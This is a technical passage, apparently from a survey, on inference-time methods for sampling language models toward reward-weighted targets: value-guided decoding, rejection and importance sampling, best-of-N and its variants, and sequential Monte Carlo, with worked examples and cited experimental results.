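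The difference can reverse which option is more likely to be chosen. Zhou and colleagues consider a first token that leads either to a certain reward of 0.1 or to a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The certain option has the higher expected reward. If both options have equal probability under the base model and β is 0.1, the expected-reward rule gives the certain option a probability of 62%, while the target gives the gamble more than 99%. The expected-reward rule, from Mudgal and colleagues, is the exact optimum of a token-by-token objective, which assumes that the base model writes everything after the current token. They did not set out to sample the target, and they acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than one for whole outputs.

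Always taking the token with the highest value doesn't sample the target either. In the two-token example it returns BY every time, although BY should make up only half of the outputs. It also ignores the base probability, so in a large vocabulary it may choose a token that the base model would almost never produce. It can also miss the highest reward. In the gamble above, the token with the highest expected reward leads to a certain 0.1 instead of a chance at 1.

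Mudgal and colleagues describe a version that samples several candidates for the next block of text from the base model and keeps the one with the highest value. They report that it needs up to ten times fewer candidates to reach the same reward as choosing among complete responses. The number of candidates then plays the role of β. In the two-token example with one-token blocks, two candidates give B a probability of 0.64, which happens to be near the target, but four give it 0.87.

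Zhou and colleagues tested their decoder on mathematics with frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama models and a 1-billion-parameter value network. In each of two rounds, the guided model generated the beginning of each solution and the base model finished it, so that the network trained on texts like those it would later score. The comparison method used the expected reward, as in controlled decoding. All results are for β = 0.1, and accuracy refers to a single sampled answer.

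| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Expected reward: accuracy (KL from base) | Q♯: accuracy (KL from base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

The accuracy gains over the expected-reward rule are small. On MATH, the 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 amount to seven of the 500 test problems. The KL reduction is much larger and appears in all four rows. A 1-billion-parameter value network also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%.

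These numbers also imply that the decoder was far from its target. At β = 0.1, as calculated earlier, nearly all of the target's answers are correct even on problems where only 1% of the base model's are. Without guidance, Llama 3.1 8B already scored 57% on MATH by majority vote over eight samples, so it could solve many of the problems that the guided model still missed. The limiting factor was presumably the value network, which could not identify failing solutions early enough.

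The same decoder did much better when the base model's mistake was confined to one token. In a path-finding task, several paths lead away from a central node, and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pretraining taught the model to pick a first node at random and follow that path to its end. Both value-guided decoders reached nearly perfect accuracy, while REINFORCE and RPO, which fine-tuned the model itself, did no better than the random choice. The outcome is almost certain once the first node is fixed, so the expected reward gives the right ranking here as well.

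### How errors in the value build up

Suppose a decoder uses estimates V_θ for unfinished texts and the exact weight at the last token. Multiplying its next-token probabilities shows that its probability for a finished text x is proportional to

p0(x)·φ(x) · Π [ V_θ(u) / Σ p0(c | u)·V_θ(uc) ]

where the product runs over the unfinished beginnings u of x, from one token upwards. Each factor is 1 if the estimates obey the recursion at u. Otherwise the violations multiply along the text. The last-token shortcut is the special case in which every unfinished text has an estimated value of 1, and the factor 1/2.5 after B is exactly its error.

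Rohatgi and colleagues show how quickly small errors in the value estimate add up. Their base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the target forbids c, so a and b should each appear half the time. If the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the decoder writes a with probability 0.524. A text of 10,000 letters then contains about 5,238 a's on average, while the target gives an average of 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Every text still satisfies the constraint, so the pass rate would not reveal the problem.

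An estimate can also be roughly right and still be useless. In a second example, the estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one token shorter. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for every candidate next token, so the decoder reproduces the base model.

A low training loss doesn't rule out such failures. If one output in a million passes a checker, a network that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only one in a million but provides no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples given only a bound on the additive error of the value or on the mean squared error of its logarithm.

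Errors don't build up if the estimates obey the recursion exactly, because they are then the true values for a slightly different weight. One way to ensure this is to train a second language model q and use q(u)/p0(u) as the value. The ratio obeys the recursion for any q, since q's next-token probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in earlier experiments, such implicit values guided decoding better than values from a separate network.

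For networks without this property, Rohatgi and colleagues let the decoder delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, moves from the current text u either to an extension uc, with probability proportional to p0(c | u)·V_θ(uc), or back to the text without its last token, with probability proportional to V_θ(u). With these proportions, the process in the long run crosses each link between a text and its extension equally often in both directions. It therefore visits finished texts in proportion to p0(x)φ(x), provided that the final weights are exact. Errors at unfinished texts only affect how long this takes. If the estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length, and obtaining a finished text takes up to the cube. (Sequential Monte Carlo corrects such errors differently, by resampling a set of partial texts.)

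In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the process at the first finished text to save time, which they concede can bias the samples. They used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to write test cases for a Python function and compared the valid ones with the target over 20 runs. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was nearly the same (37.4% and 37.0%), and backtracking generally used more computation.

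## Drawing finished samples and choosing among them

A program can draw several complete outputs from the base model, compute their weights and use the weights to choose which one to return. Unlike token-by-token decoding, this does not require estimating how each unfinished text will turn out, because the scorer is applied directly to finished outputs. The method needs only samples and scores, and the computation it requires depends mainly on the number of draws.

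### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann introduced in 1951, requires a number M that no weight exceeds.

1. Draw an output x from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability φ(x)/M.
3. If it fails, discard it and return to step 1.

Each round returns x with probability p0(x)φ(x)/M, which is proportional to the target, so an accepted output is an exact sample. The overall probability of acceptance is Z/M, so one sample takes M/Z draws on average. In the two-token example, M is 4. The sampler accepts BY every time and the other outputs a quarter of the time, so a round returns BY with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.2. BY therefore makes up half of the accepted outputs, as it does under the target, and each accepted output takes 4/1.6 = 2.5 draws on average.

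An unlucky run can take longer. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that after (M/Z)·log(1/δ) draws, the probability that none has been accepted is below δ. For δ = 1%, that is 12 draws in the example.

M is easy to find when the weight is a probability or a pass-or-fail check, because M = 1 works. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, M has to be about 22,000. A learned reward model may have no known upper limit. If M is too small, the outputs with the largest weights come out too rarely, and if it is too large, the sampler rejects more draws than necessary.

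### Importance resampling

Importance resampling draws a fixed number K of outputs from a proposal and returns one with probability proportional to its importance weight. This weight is φ if the proposal is the base model.

With K = 1 this is ordinary sampling from the proposal, and as K grows the output distribution approaches the target. In the two-token example, the probability of choosing BY is 0.30 at K = 2, 0.38 at K = 4 and 0.47 at K = 16, compared with 0.5 under the target. It is below 0.5 because BY can be chosen only if it is in the batch, and small batches often don't contain it.

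The effective sample size of a weighted batch is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Its ratio to K approaches Z²/E[φ²], with the average taken over the base model. In the example, E[φ²] is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, so the ratio is 2.56/4 = 0.64, and 100 weighted samples are equivalent to about 64 equally weighted ones. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the link between effective sample size and the χ²-divergence, which is the variance of φ/Z under the base model. The ratio equals 1/(1 + χ²).

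The effective sample size of a single batch can be misleading. Four draws contain no BY with probability 0.41. All the weights are then equal, so the estimated effective sample size is four, even though the batch misses half of the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, likewise warn against judging convergence by a variance estimated from the same draws.

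### Best-of-N and its distribution

Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score, which may come from a reward model, a checker or the model's own likelihood. It needs neither M nor β. In the two-token example, it returns BY if at least one draw is BY, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N, or 0.36 at N = 2 and 0.59 at N = 4.

For the general case, let F(x) be the probability that a base output scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than x only if all N draws do, which has probability F(x)^N. If no two outputs have the same reward, subtracting the cases in which every draw scores lower gives the probability of x:

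P_N(x) = F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N

Now suppose that every single output has a negligible probability. The percentile u = F(x) is then uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, and the largest of N such percentiles has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence from the base model is

KL(best-of-N‖p0) = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u]

The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, it is 1.84 at N = 16 and only 5.9 at N = 1,000.

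Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is an upper bound for models with finitely many outputs. The gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is accurate when N²δ is far below 1. This usually holds for long texts but not for short answers. For a fair coin with heads as the preferred outcome, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

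Ties have the same effect even for long texts. If a checker passes a share s of the base model's outputs and the program breaks ties at random, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/s). In the two-token example, that limit is log 5, or 1.61, and the true divergence at N = 16 is 1.44, while the formula gives 1.84. A plot of reward against the formula would then overstate how far best-of-N has moved from the base model.

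Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-N output beats a single base output with probability at most N/(N + 1). This bound rises from 0.80 at N = 4 to 0.94 at N = 16 and reaches 0.99 only at N = 99. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate best-of-N to avoid drawing N samples each time.

### How best-of-N differs from exponential weighting

Best-of-N multiplies the base model's density at an output by N·u^(N−1), where u is the output's reward percentile under the base model. Because this factor equals N·exp((N − 1)·log u), best-of-N samples exactly from an exponentially weighted target with reward log u and β = 1/(N − 1). The original reward affects this target only through how it ranks outputs.

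When the reward takes only two values, best-of-N matches the target for some β, because both raise the share of the higher-reward group and preserve the proportions within each group. In the two-token example, best-of-4 matches the target with β ≈ 0.79.

The difference can be large with three reward levels. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) considers three outputs with base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle output is only slightly better than the worst, but it outranks three quarters of draws.

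| | Worst | Middle | Best | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Exponentially weighted target with the same KL from the base model (0.42) | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Most of best-of-4's divergence comes from the middle output, which adds little reward. The loss is much smaller when rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-16 then raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for the target with the same divergence. The target's gain in this case is √(2·KL) standard deviations, and Verdun and colleagues cite experiments in which reward also grew with the square root of the divergence. Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that best-of-N's trade-off between reward and divergence is asymptotically optimal, which may help explain why it often does well in experiments.

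### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N takes the size of the rewards into account. It draws N outputs and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). This is importance resampling with the base model as the proposal. For a fixed N, it approaches best-of-N as β approaches zero, and sampling from the base model as β grows.

Verdun and colleagues bound its distance from the target:

KL(target‖soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N)

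CV is the standard deviation of the weight divided by its mean, so CV² is the χ²-divergence from before. In the two-token example, CV² is 0.5625. At N = 4, the bound is 0.13 and the true divergence is 0.03. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the true divergence in this example falls roughly as 1/N².

For rewards between 0 and 1, they also show that the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N for every base model. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 3 draws at β = 1, 14 at β = 0.5 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. The expected reward falls short of the target's by at most a fraction m/(m + N), where m is M/Z − 1 and M is exp(1/β). In the example, m is 1.5, so the bound at N = 4 is 27%. The actual shortfall is 24%.

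Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, point out that as N grows, soft best-of-N converges to the optimum of the KL-penalised fine-tuning objective with the same β. Their proof requires N to be on the order of exp(2·r_max/β), up to a logarithmic factor, where r_max is the highest possible reward. At r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 500 million draws. This many draws is sufficient, but the figure comes from a worst-case bound on the relative error for every output, so it is a poor guide to typical cases.

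The same argument applies to images. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, is meant to sample from the density p(x | c)·p(c | x)^w, where c is the prompt and w sets the strength. At each step it amplifies the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt. Jiao and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the resulting samples generally don't follow the intended density. Drawing N complete images for the prompt and choosing one with probability proportional to p(c | x)^w gives samples whose distribution converges to that density as N grows. But this multiplies the computation needed for generation by N and also requires estimating p(c | x) for every candidate.

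### Why the number of draws grows exponentially

A rule that chooses among N outputs drawn from the base model can return x only if x is among them, which has probability at most N·p0(x). So no output can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, and the result diverges from the base model by at most log N. Matching a target with a divergence of 10 takes at least e¹⁰ draws, or about 22,000.

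Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(KL(target‖base)) draws are also enough for accurate reweighted averages, provided that the log weight stays close to its mean under the target. Under that condition, a typical target output is about exp(KL) times as likely under the target as under the base model. With far fewer draws, the batch will probably contain no typical target outputs, and reweighting cannot add them.

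For example, suppose a base output is 100 fair coin flips, while in the target each flip comes up heads with probability 0.7. The following table compares three measures of how much sampling is needed.

| Measure | What it determines | Two-token example | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(KL(target‖base)) | Draws for accurate averages | 1.25 | 3,700 |
| 1 + χ² | Draws per effective sample | 1.56 | 2.8 million |
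| M/Z | Draws per exact sample by rejection | 2.5 | 410 trillion |

The measures always come in this order, and they are equal when the weight can only be 0 or 1. The figure of 3,700 is uncertain by a factor of about 50 because the log weight varies from output to output. The χ² figure is much higher because rare outputs with very large weights dominate the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the first two measures has no upper limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the second to measure how well a base model covers good responses, and proves that quality can fall at large N if the reward is imperfect.

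Doubling the length to 200 flips squares every number in the last column. Rejection sampling each flip separately would take far less computation, needing only 1.4 draws per flip, or 140 draws for an exact output of length 100. Real text rarely splits into independent parts like this.

The exponential growth in the number of draws matters most for rare outputs. If the base model writes a certain kind of proof once in a million attempts and the target should contain it 10% of the time, any selection rule needs at least 100,000 draws. Estimating the target's probability of a rare event A is even harder. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that getting the ratio of the estimate to the true probability close to 1 takes about exp(KL(σ_A‖p0)) draws, where σ_A is the target conditional on A.

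### Trading accuracy for fewer draws

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) introduced quasi-rejection sampling, which replaces rejection sampling's bound M with a cap C that some weights may exceed. It accepts an output x with probability min(1, w(x)/C), where w is the importance weight. The accepted outputs follow a distribution proportional to min(p0(x)φ(x), C·q(x)), so outputs whose weights exceed C appear too rarely.

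| Cap C in the two-token example | Draws per output | Probability of BY | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Eikema and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the target's probability of outputs above the cap. The bound is loose here (0.5 for every cap below 4), but the program can estimate both the distance and the acceptance rate from one batch of draws. These estimates rely on importance weights, so they too can miss outputs that the batch doesn't contain.

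Quasi-rejection sampling is most useful with a better proposal than the base model. To generate texts containing "Wikileaks" with GPT-2, Eikema and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 with prompts about Wikileaks and from a version fine-tuned for the task. Both produce the word far more often than the base model does, but nobody knows a bound on their importance weights. In a test with two Poisson distributions, where no finite bound exists, the method came within a total variation distance of 10⁻⁴ of the target while accepting a quarter of its draws.

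Block and Polyanskiy show that if only the KL divergence is known, a capped sampler of this kind can guarantee a total variation distance of ε with roughly exp(KL/ε) draws. For some pairs of distributions, no selection rule can do much better. This is more than exp(KL) draws because the guarantee also covers weights whose logarithm varies widely.

### Stopping early

Best-of-N uses the same number of draws for every prompt, even if the first response is excellent. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, generate responses one at a time. They stop once the best reward so far exceeds a threshold, the point at which the expected gain from another draw just offsets the compute it uses. The reward distribution is unknown, so the method estimates its upper tail from the responses generated so far and errs towards continuing.

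They tested this on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, using 960 stored responses for each combination. The adaptive rule matched the quality of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer responses, and the savings were largest for the strictest quality targets. With equal budgets, it beat best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons for most of the cost settings.

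Generating responses one at a time, however, is slower than generating them in parallel. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) therefore allows at most two batches. After the first, the program compares the improvement it expects from a second batch with the predicted compute and waiting time. In simulations that counted responses but not waiting time, it matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. With perfect knowledge of each prompt's reward distribution, it would have used 25.0% fewer, so estimation error eliminated more than half of the possible saving.

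Without the two-batch limit, a program that knows the reward distribution could use 48.75% fewer draws than best-of-40. If it draws until a response exceeds percentile τ, it needs 1/(1 − τ) draws on average and returns an average percentile of (1 + τ)/2. It therefore matches best-of-40's average percentile of 40/41 with an average of 20.5 draws. This rule is rejection sampling with a weight of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so it samples from the base model conditional on the reward exceeding the threshold. It departs somewhat further from the base model than best-of-40 does, with a KL divergence of log 20.5, or 3.02, compared with 2.71.

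When waiting time counts as well as computation, the savings from Jacobson and colleagues' rule depend on the server. If a batch takes equally long whatever its size, they find that the rule reduces the combined total of computation and waiting by at most 0.5%. If the time grows in proportion to batch size and one second of waiting counts as much as 100 responses, the reduction reaches 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignores how long the first batch took. They have not yet tested the rule on a live server. Other methods save computation within each response. Speculative Rejection, for example, scores partial responses and abandons the weak ones, and Jacobson and colleagues describe it as compatible with their rule.

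## Sequential Monte Carlo for text

Best-of-N uses as much computation on a text that went wrong in its first line as on one that is going well. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends several unfinished texts in parallel and replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones along the way. Like value-guided decoding, it relies on estimates of how each text will turn out, but it corrects for errors in those estimates with importance weights.

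### The algorithm

SMC keeps K partial texts, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. It needs a proposal q(c | u) for the next token and an estimate V_θ(u) of the value of an unfinished text, with V_θ set to 1 for the empty text. It then repeats three steps.

1. Extend: for each unfinished particle u, draw a next token c from q(c | u).
2. Reweight: multiply the particle's weight by the incremental weight

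   p0(c | u)/q(c | u) · V_θ(uc)/V_θ(u)

If c finishes the text, the true weight φ(uc) replaces V_θ(uc).
3. Resample: if the weights have become too uneven, draw K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each new particle gets the average of the old weights.

When all the texts are finished, the program returns one with probability proportional to its weight. Without the resampling in step 3, the value estimates cancel from one token to the next and each text's final weight is p0(x)φ(x)/q(x), so SMC reduces to importance resampling.

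Take four particles in the two-token example, with the base model as the proposal and the exact values of 1 after A and 2.5 after B. Suppose the first tokens are A, A, A and B. The weights are 1, 1, 1 and 2.5, with an average of 1.375. Resampling produces 1.8 copies of B on average. If it produces two, the run might continue like this:

| Particle after resampling | Weight | Finished text | Final factor φ/V | Final weight |
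|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.375 | AX | 1 | 1.375 |
| A | 1.375 | AX | 1 | 1.375 |
| B | 1.375 | BX | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| B | 1.375 | BY | 1.6 | 2.2 |

This run returns BY with probability 2.2/5.5 = 0.4. Its average final weight, 1.375, is an estimate of Z, which is 1.6.

SMC helps more with longer outputs. In the earlier example of 100 coin flips, weighting whole outputs took 2.8 million draws per effective sample, because a single flip takes 1.16 draws and this factor multiplies over the flips. SMC with exact values reweights after every flip, so the errors add up instead of multiplying. It needs about 1,600 particles to estimate Z with a relative standard error of 10%, while weighting whole outputs needs roughly 280 million draws. This is a best case, because the flips are independent and the values are exact.

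### What a wrong value costs

SMC's weighted totals remain correct on average even if the value estimates are wrong. Every estimate that enters a particle's weight at one token cancels at the next, and the true weight φ replaces the last estimate. Resampling also preserves each particle's expected total weight, because a particle with weight w out of a total W gets K·w/W copies on average, each with weight W/K. As Zhao and colleagues note, the estimate of Z is therefore unbiased for any choice of values. However, the values must be positive for every beginning that could lead to a positive weight, because resampling never keeps a particle with weight zero.

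Swapping the two values in the example gives A 2.5 and B 1. After the first tokens A, A, A and B, resampling eliminates B with probability 0.61, and a run that loses B estimates Z as 0.85. B's descendants carry larger weights in the remaining runs, so the average estimate over all runs with these first tokens is still 1.375, as with the correct values. But the estimates vary much more, and the returned text depends on weights normalised within a single run, so for any finite K its distribution only approximates the target.

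| Four particles, base model as proposal | Probability of returning BY |
|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.38 |
| Resampling after the first token, exact values | 0.41 |
| Resampling after the first token, swapped values | 0.28 |
| Target | 0.50 |

All three methods approach 0.5 as K grows. With few particles, however, resampling on bad values is worse than not resampling at all.

### Choosing the proposal

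With the base model as the proposal, the incremental weight is V_θ(uc)/V_θ(u). Each particle needs one value estimate per step, and the program doesn't need access to the token probabilities. However, many particles will get poor continuations, and SMC can only remove them afterwards.

The alternative is to draw the next token in proportion to p0(c | u)·V_θ(uc), as value-guided decoding does. The incremental weight becomes

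Σ p0(c | u)·V_θ(uc) / V_θ(u)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is the same whichever token the program draws, and it equals 1 if the estimates obey the value recursion. Otherwise it is the reciprocal of the factor by which value-guided decoding distorts the text's probability at that point, so the weights undo the distortion. With exact values at every step, including the last, all particles have equal weights and a single one is an exact sample.

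Zhao and colleagues prove that this proposal minimizes the variance of the one-step weight. At the final token, however, it requires evaluating φ for every token in the vocabulary, which would take too long if φ comes from a separate reward model. For that token, they instead use a learned approximation of φ in the proposal, then correct the weight using the true φ for the token drawn.

They compared the two proposals on a rare event. A 33-million-parameter story model had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with text that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such story by ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with the base model as the proposal came close to the target distribution when given enough particles. The value-weighted proposal needed orders of magnitude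 fewer particles to come as close. With that proposal, resampling made no visible difference, because the values had already influenced the choice of each token.

### When to resample

Without resampling, the particles' weights become more unequal as the text grows, because each token multiplies every weight by another random factor. In a long text, one particle often ends up with nearly all the weight, and the computation used for the others is wasted.

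Resampling evens out the weights but duplicates some particles. Even if ten particles have equal weights, drawing ten with replacement keeps only 6.5 distinct ones on average. Programs therefore usually resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles.

Frequent resampling leads to another kind of collapse, in which all the particles descend from the same few beginnings. With equal weights, all K particles share a single ancestor after about 2K rounds of resampling, and uneven weights make this happen sooner. If a program resampled ten particles at each of 500 tokens, the finished texts would typically differ only in about the last 20. The effective sample size wouldn't reveal this, because it measures the weights and not the texts. A mistake in the shared opening also couldn't be corrected, because every particle would contain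 it.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) reduce duplication by extending each unfinished particle several times and then selecting K distinct candidates from the larger set. They adjust the weights so that the estimates stay unbiased. They also store the network's intermediate results for shared beginnings, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of beam search, a standard method that retains the most probable partial texts.

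### Steering with constraints

For a pass-or-fail rule, an ordinary program can often score the partial texts, so nobody has to train a value network. Lew and colleagues asked a language model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. The usual approach, masking, sets a token's probability to zero if it would break the rule immediately. The masked model still wrote "infl" and "mortg", the beginnings of words it wasn't allowed to finish.

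SMC can use the masked model as its proposal. The incremental weight is then the total probability the base model gives to the permitted tokens. After "infl" that total is small, so the particle loses most of its weight and will probably disappear at the next resampling. Beam search with a large beam fails differently, because it searches for the single most probable completion. Here it returned just "no", since the probability of a longer answer is spread over a huge number of variants.

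Lew and colleagues tested the method only in a small experiment, generating sentences that had to be likely after both of two prompts. Over ten runs for each number of particles, a proposal that combined both prompts gave higher estimates of log Z than one that used only the first prompt, which indicates samples closer to the target. They did not measure accuracy on any benchmark.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use sequential Monte Carlo to constrain language models on four tasks. They divide the constraints by how long they take to check. A grammar check is fast enough to run on the whole vocabulary, so it goes into the proposal as a mask. Slower checks, such as running the code written so far, are applied only to the token drawn and change the particle's weight. In the data-science task, they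 reweight after each complete line of Python instead of each token, so that the particles are at comparable points.

| Task | Slow check on partial text | Base model | Grammar mask only | SMC, 10 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a planning goal | Does a known correct plan lead to this goal? | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | Is the molecule valid so far? | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
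| Data-science code | Does it crash on the test case? | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | Do the columns belong to the tables? | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness. Much of the improvement comes from extra information in the slow checks. The planning check uses a correct plan, and the data-science check runs the code on the test case later used to grade it. Loula and colleagues found large gains in the first three tasks even when they applied the slow checks only to finished texts, as a best-of-N method would.

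Comparing SMC with importance sampling under the same constraints isolates the effect of resampling. Resampling improved results on the first three tasks and made no significant difference for database queries. SMC did at least as well with a tenth of the particles in three tasks, including database queries, and did better with a fifth of them in planning. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, so using fewer particles should usually reduce computation.

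For database queries, though, the tenfold figure can hardly be due to SMC. If resampling has no effect at equal particle counts and five particles do as well as fifty, then importance sampling must also gain little from the extra particles. The check may come too late to help, because a query usually names its columns before its tables and the program cannot compare them until much of the query is finished.

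### Scoring the steps of a solution

For mathematical reasoning, the partial scores can come from a process reward model, a network that rates a solution after each step. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write the next step of every particle and then resamples with probabilities proportional to exp(s), where s is the score of the solution so far. An iterated version keeps one finished solution and starts again with K − 1 new particles. At every step, it resamples from the new particles and the corresponding part of the kept solution.

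Unlike the algorithm above, this rule does not divide out the previous score. It therefore favours a finished solution in proportion to the product of exp(s) over all its steps, not just according to its final score. In the two-token example, using the exact values as exp(s) would give BY a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.5, because the factor of 2.5 for starting with B would never cancel. The rule is sensible if every step should be good in itself, but if only the final answer matters, it counts a promising beginning twice.

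### Agents without access to the model

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment, for example by searching a shop's website and clicking on products. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to agents whose model is available only through a commercial interface that returns text. The particles are whole sequences of actions and observations, called trajectories, and the target is the agent's distribution weighted by exp(reward/β). The agent is also the proposal, so its unknown probabilities cancel from the weights, leaving only the value ratio.

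The value network is an open model with 8 or 11 billion parameters, trained on trajectories from the agent. It predicts the remaining reward in the best of several attempts at each task, which is a rough substitute for the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. An attempt to estimate that logarithm more faithfully did no better (0.332 against 0.347 on one benchmark). The program returns the trajectory with the highest reward, so the method is in effect best-of-N with resampling along the way, and its output isn't a sample from the target.

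The following table compares it with ordinary best-of-15. Both methods use 15 trajectories. The value network runs only at the start and at the resampling points, so once it has been trained, the two methods use nearly the same computation per task. Scores are average rewards over three runs.

| Agent's model | Online shopping: best-of-15 → SMC | Science experiments: best-of-15 → SMC | Crafting game: best-of-15 → SMC |
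|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B or 11B) | 0.562 → 0.625 | 0.311 → 0.347 | 0.296 → 0.543 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 → 0.488 | 0.616 → 0.673 | 0.728 → 0.852 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.519 → 0.543 | 0.533 → 0.597 | 0.889 → 0.790 |

SMC performs better in eight of the nine cases, and with 15 trajectories it generally matches best-of-20. The exception is GPT-5.1 in the crafting game. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent's trajectories there were short, confident and too similar for the value network to learn much from them, and that resampling therefore sometimes removed good ones.

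Resampling can do worse than best-of-N even with exact values, because it raises the average reward of the batch, while best-of-N depends on the maximum. Suppose one of two trajectories is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. Best-of-2 always succeeds, but resampling at β = 1 keeps two copies of the failing trajectory 7% of the time.

SMC's performance depends heavily on the quality of the partial scores. When Hwang and colleagues asked an untrained Llama model to rate each partial trajectory, SMC beat best-of-15 in four of the nine cases, lost in four and tied in one. Scores from the trained network did better than these ratings in every case except GPT-5.1 in the crafting game.

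More resampling didn't always help. In the shopping task, the best schedule was a single round after the sixth of ten steps, and in the crafting game four rounds did worse than one or two. Fixed schedules, which Hwang and colleagues chose by validation, also beat the usual rule of resampling when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of K. With five shopping trajectories, best-of-5 scored 0.385, the usual rule scored 0.387 with a 10% threshold and 0.435 with a 90% threshold, and the fixed schedule scored 0.454. The 10% threshold may never have triggered resampling. If β is 1, as in their listed settings, and predicted rewards stay between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than e times another, so the effective sample size stays above 78% of K.

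Hwang and colleagues also compared SMC with training the agent by reinforcement learning, using the same 3-billion-parameter model on the science tasks. With 20 trajectories, SMC scored 0.216, and the trained agent scored 0.187 as the best of 20. With five trajectories, SMC scored lower than the trained agent, at 0.133 against 0.185. At 20 trajectories, SMC cost $148 to set up and $211 to run on the test tasks, while the trained agent cost $395 and $50. At these prices, training becomes cheaper once the agent handles more than about 1.5 times as many tasks as the test set contains.

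## Sampling from a sharpened language model

Most of the weights described so far come from outside the base model, for example from a reward model or a checker. The power distribution instead uses the base model's own probability for the whole text. The weight is φ(x) = p0(x)^(α−1), and the target is

σ(x) = p0(x)^α / Z, with α > 1

If one text is twice as likely as another under the base model, it is 2^α times as likely under the target, or 16 times at α = 4. The target is an exponential weighting of the base model with log p0(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed sampling from this target to improve a model's reasoning without training, example solutions or a checker.

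### Why a lower temperature gives a different distribution

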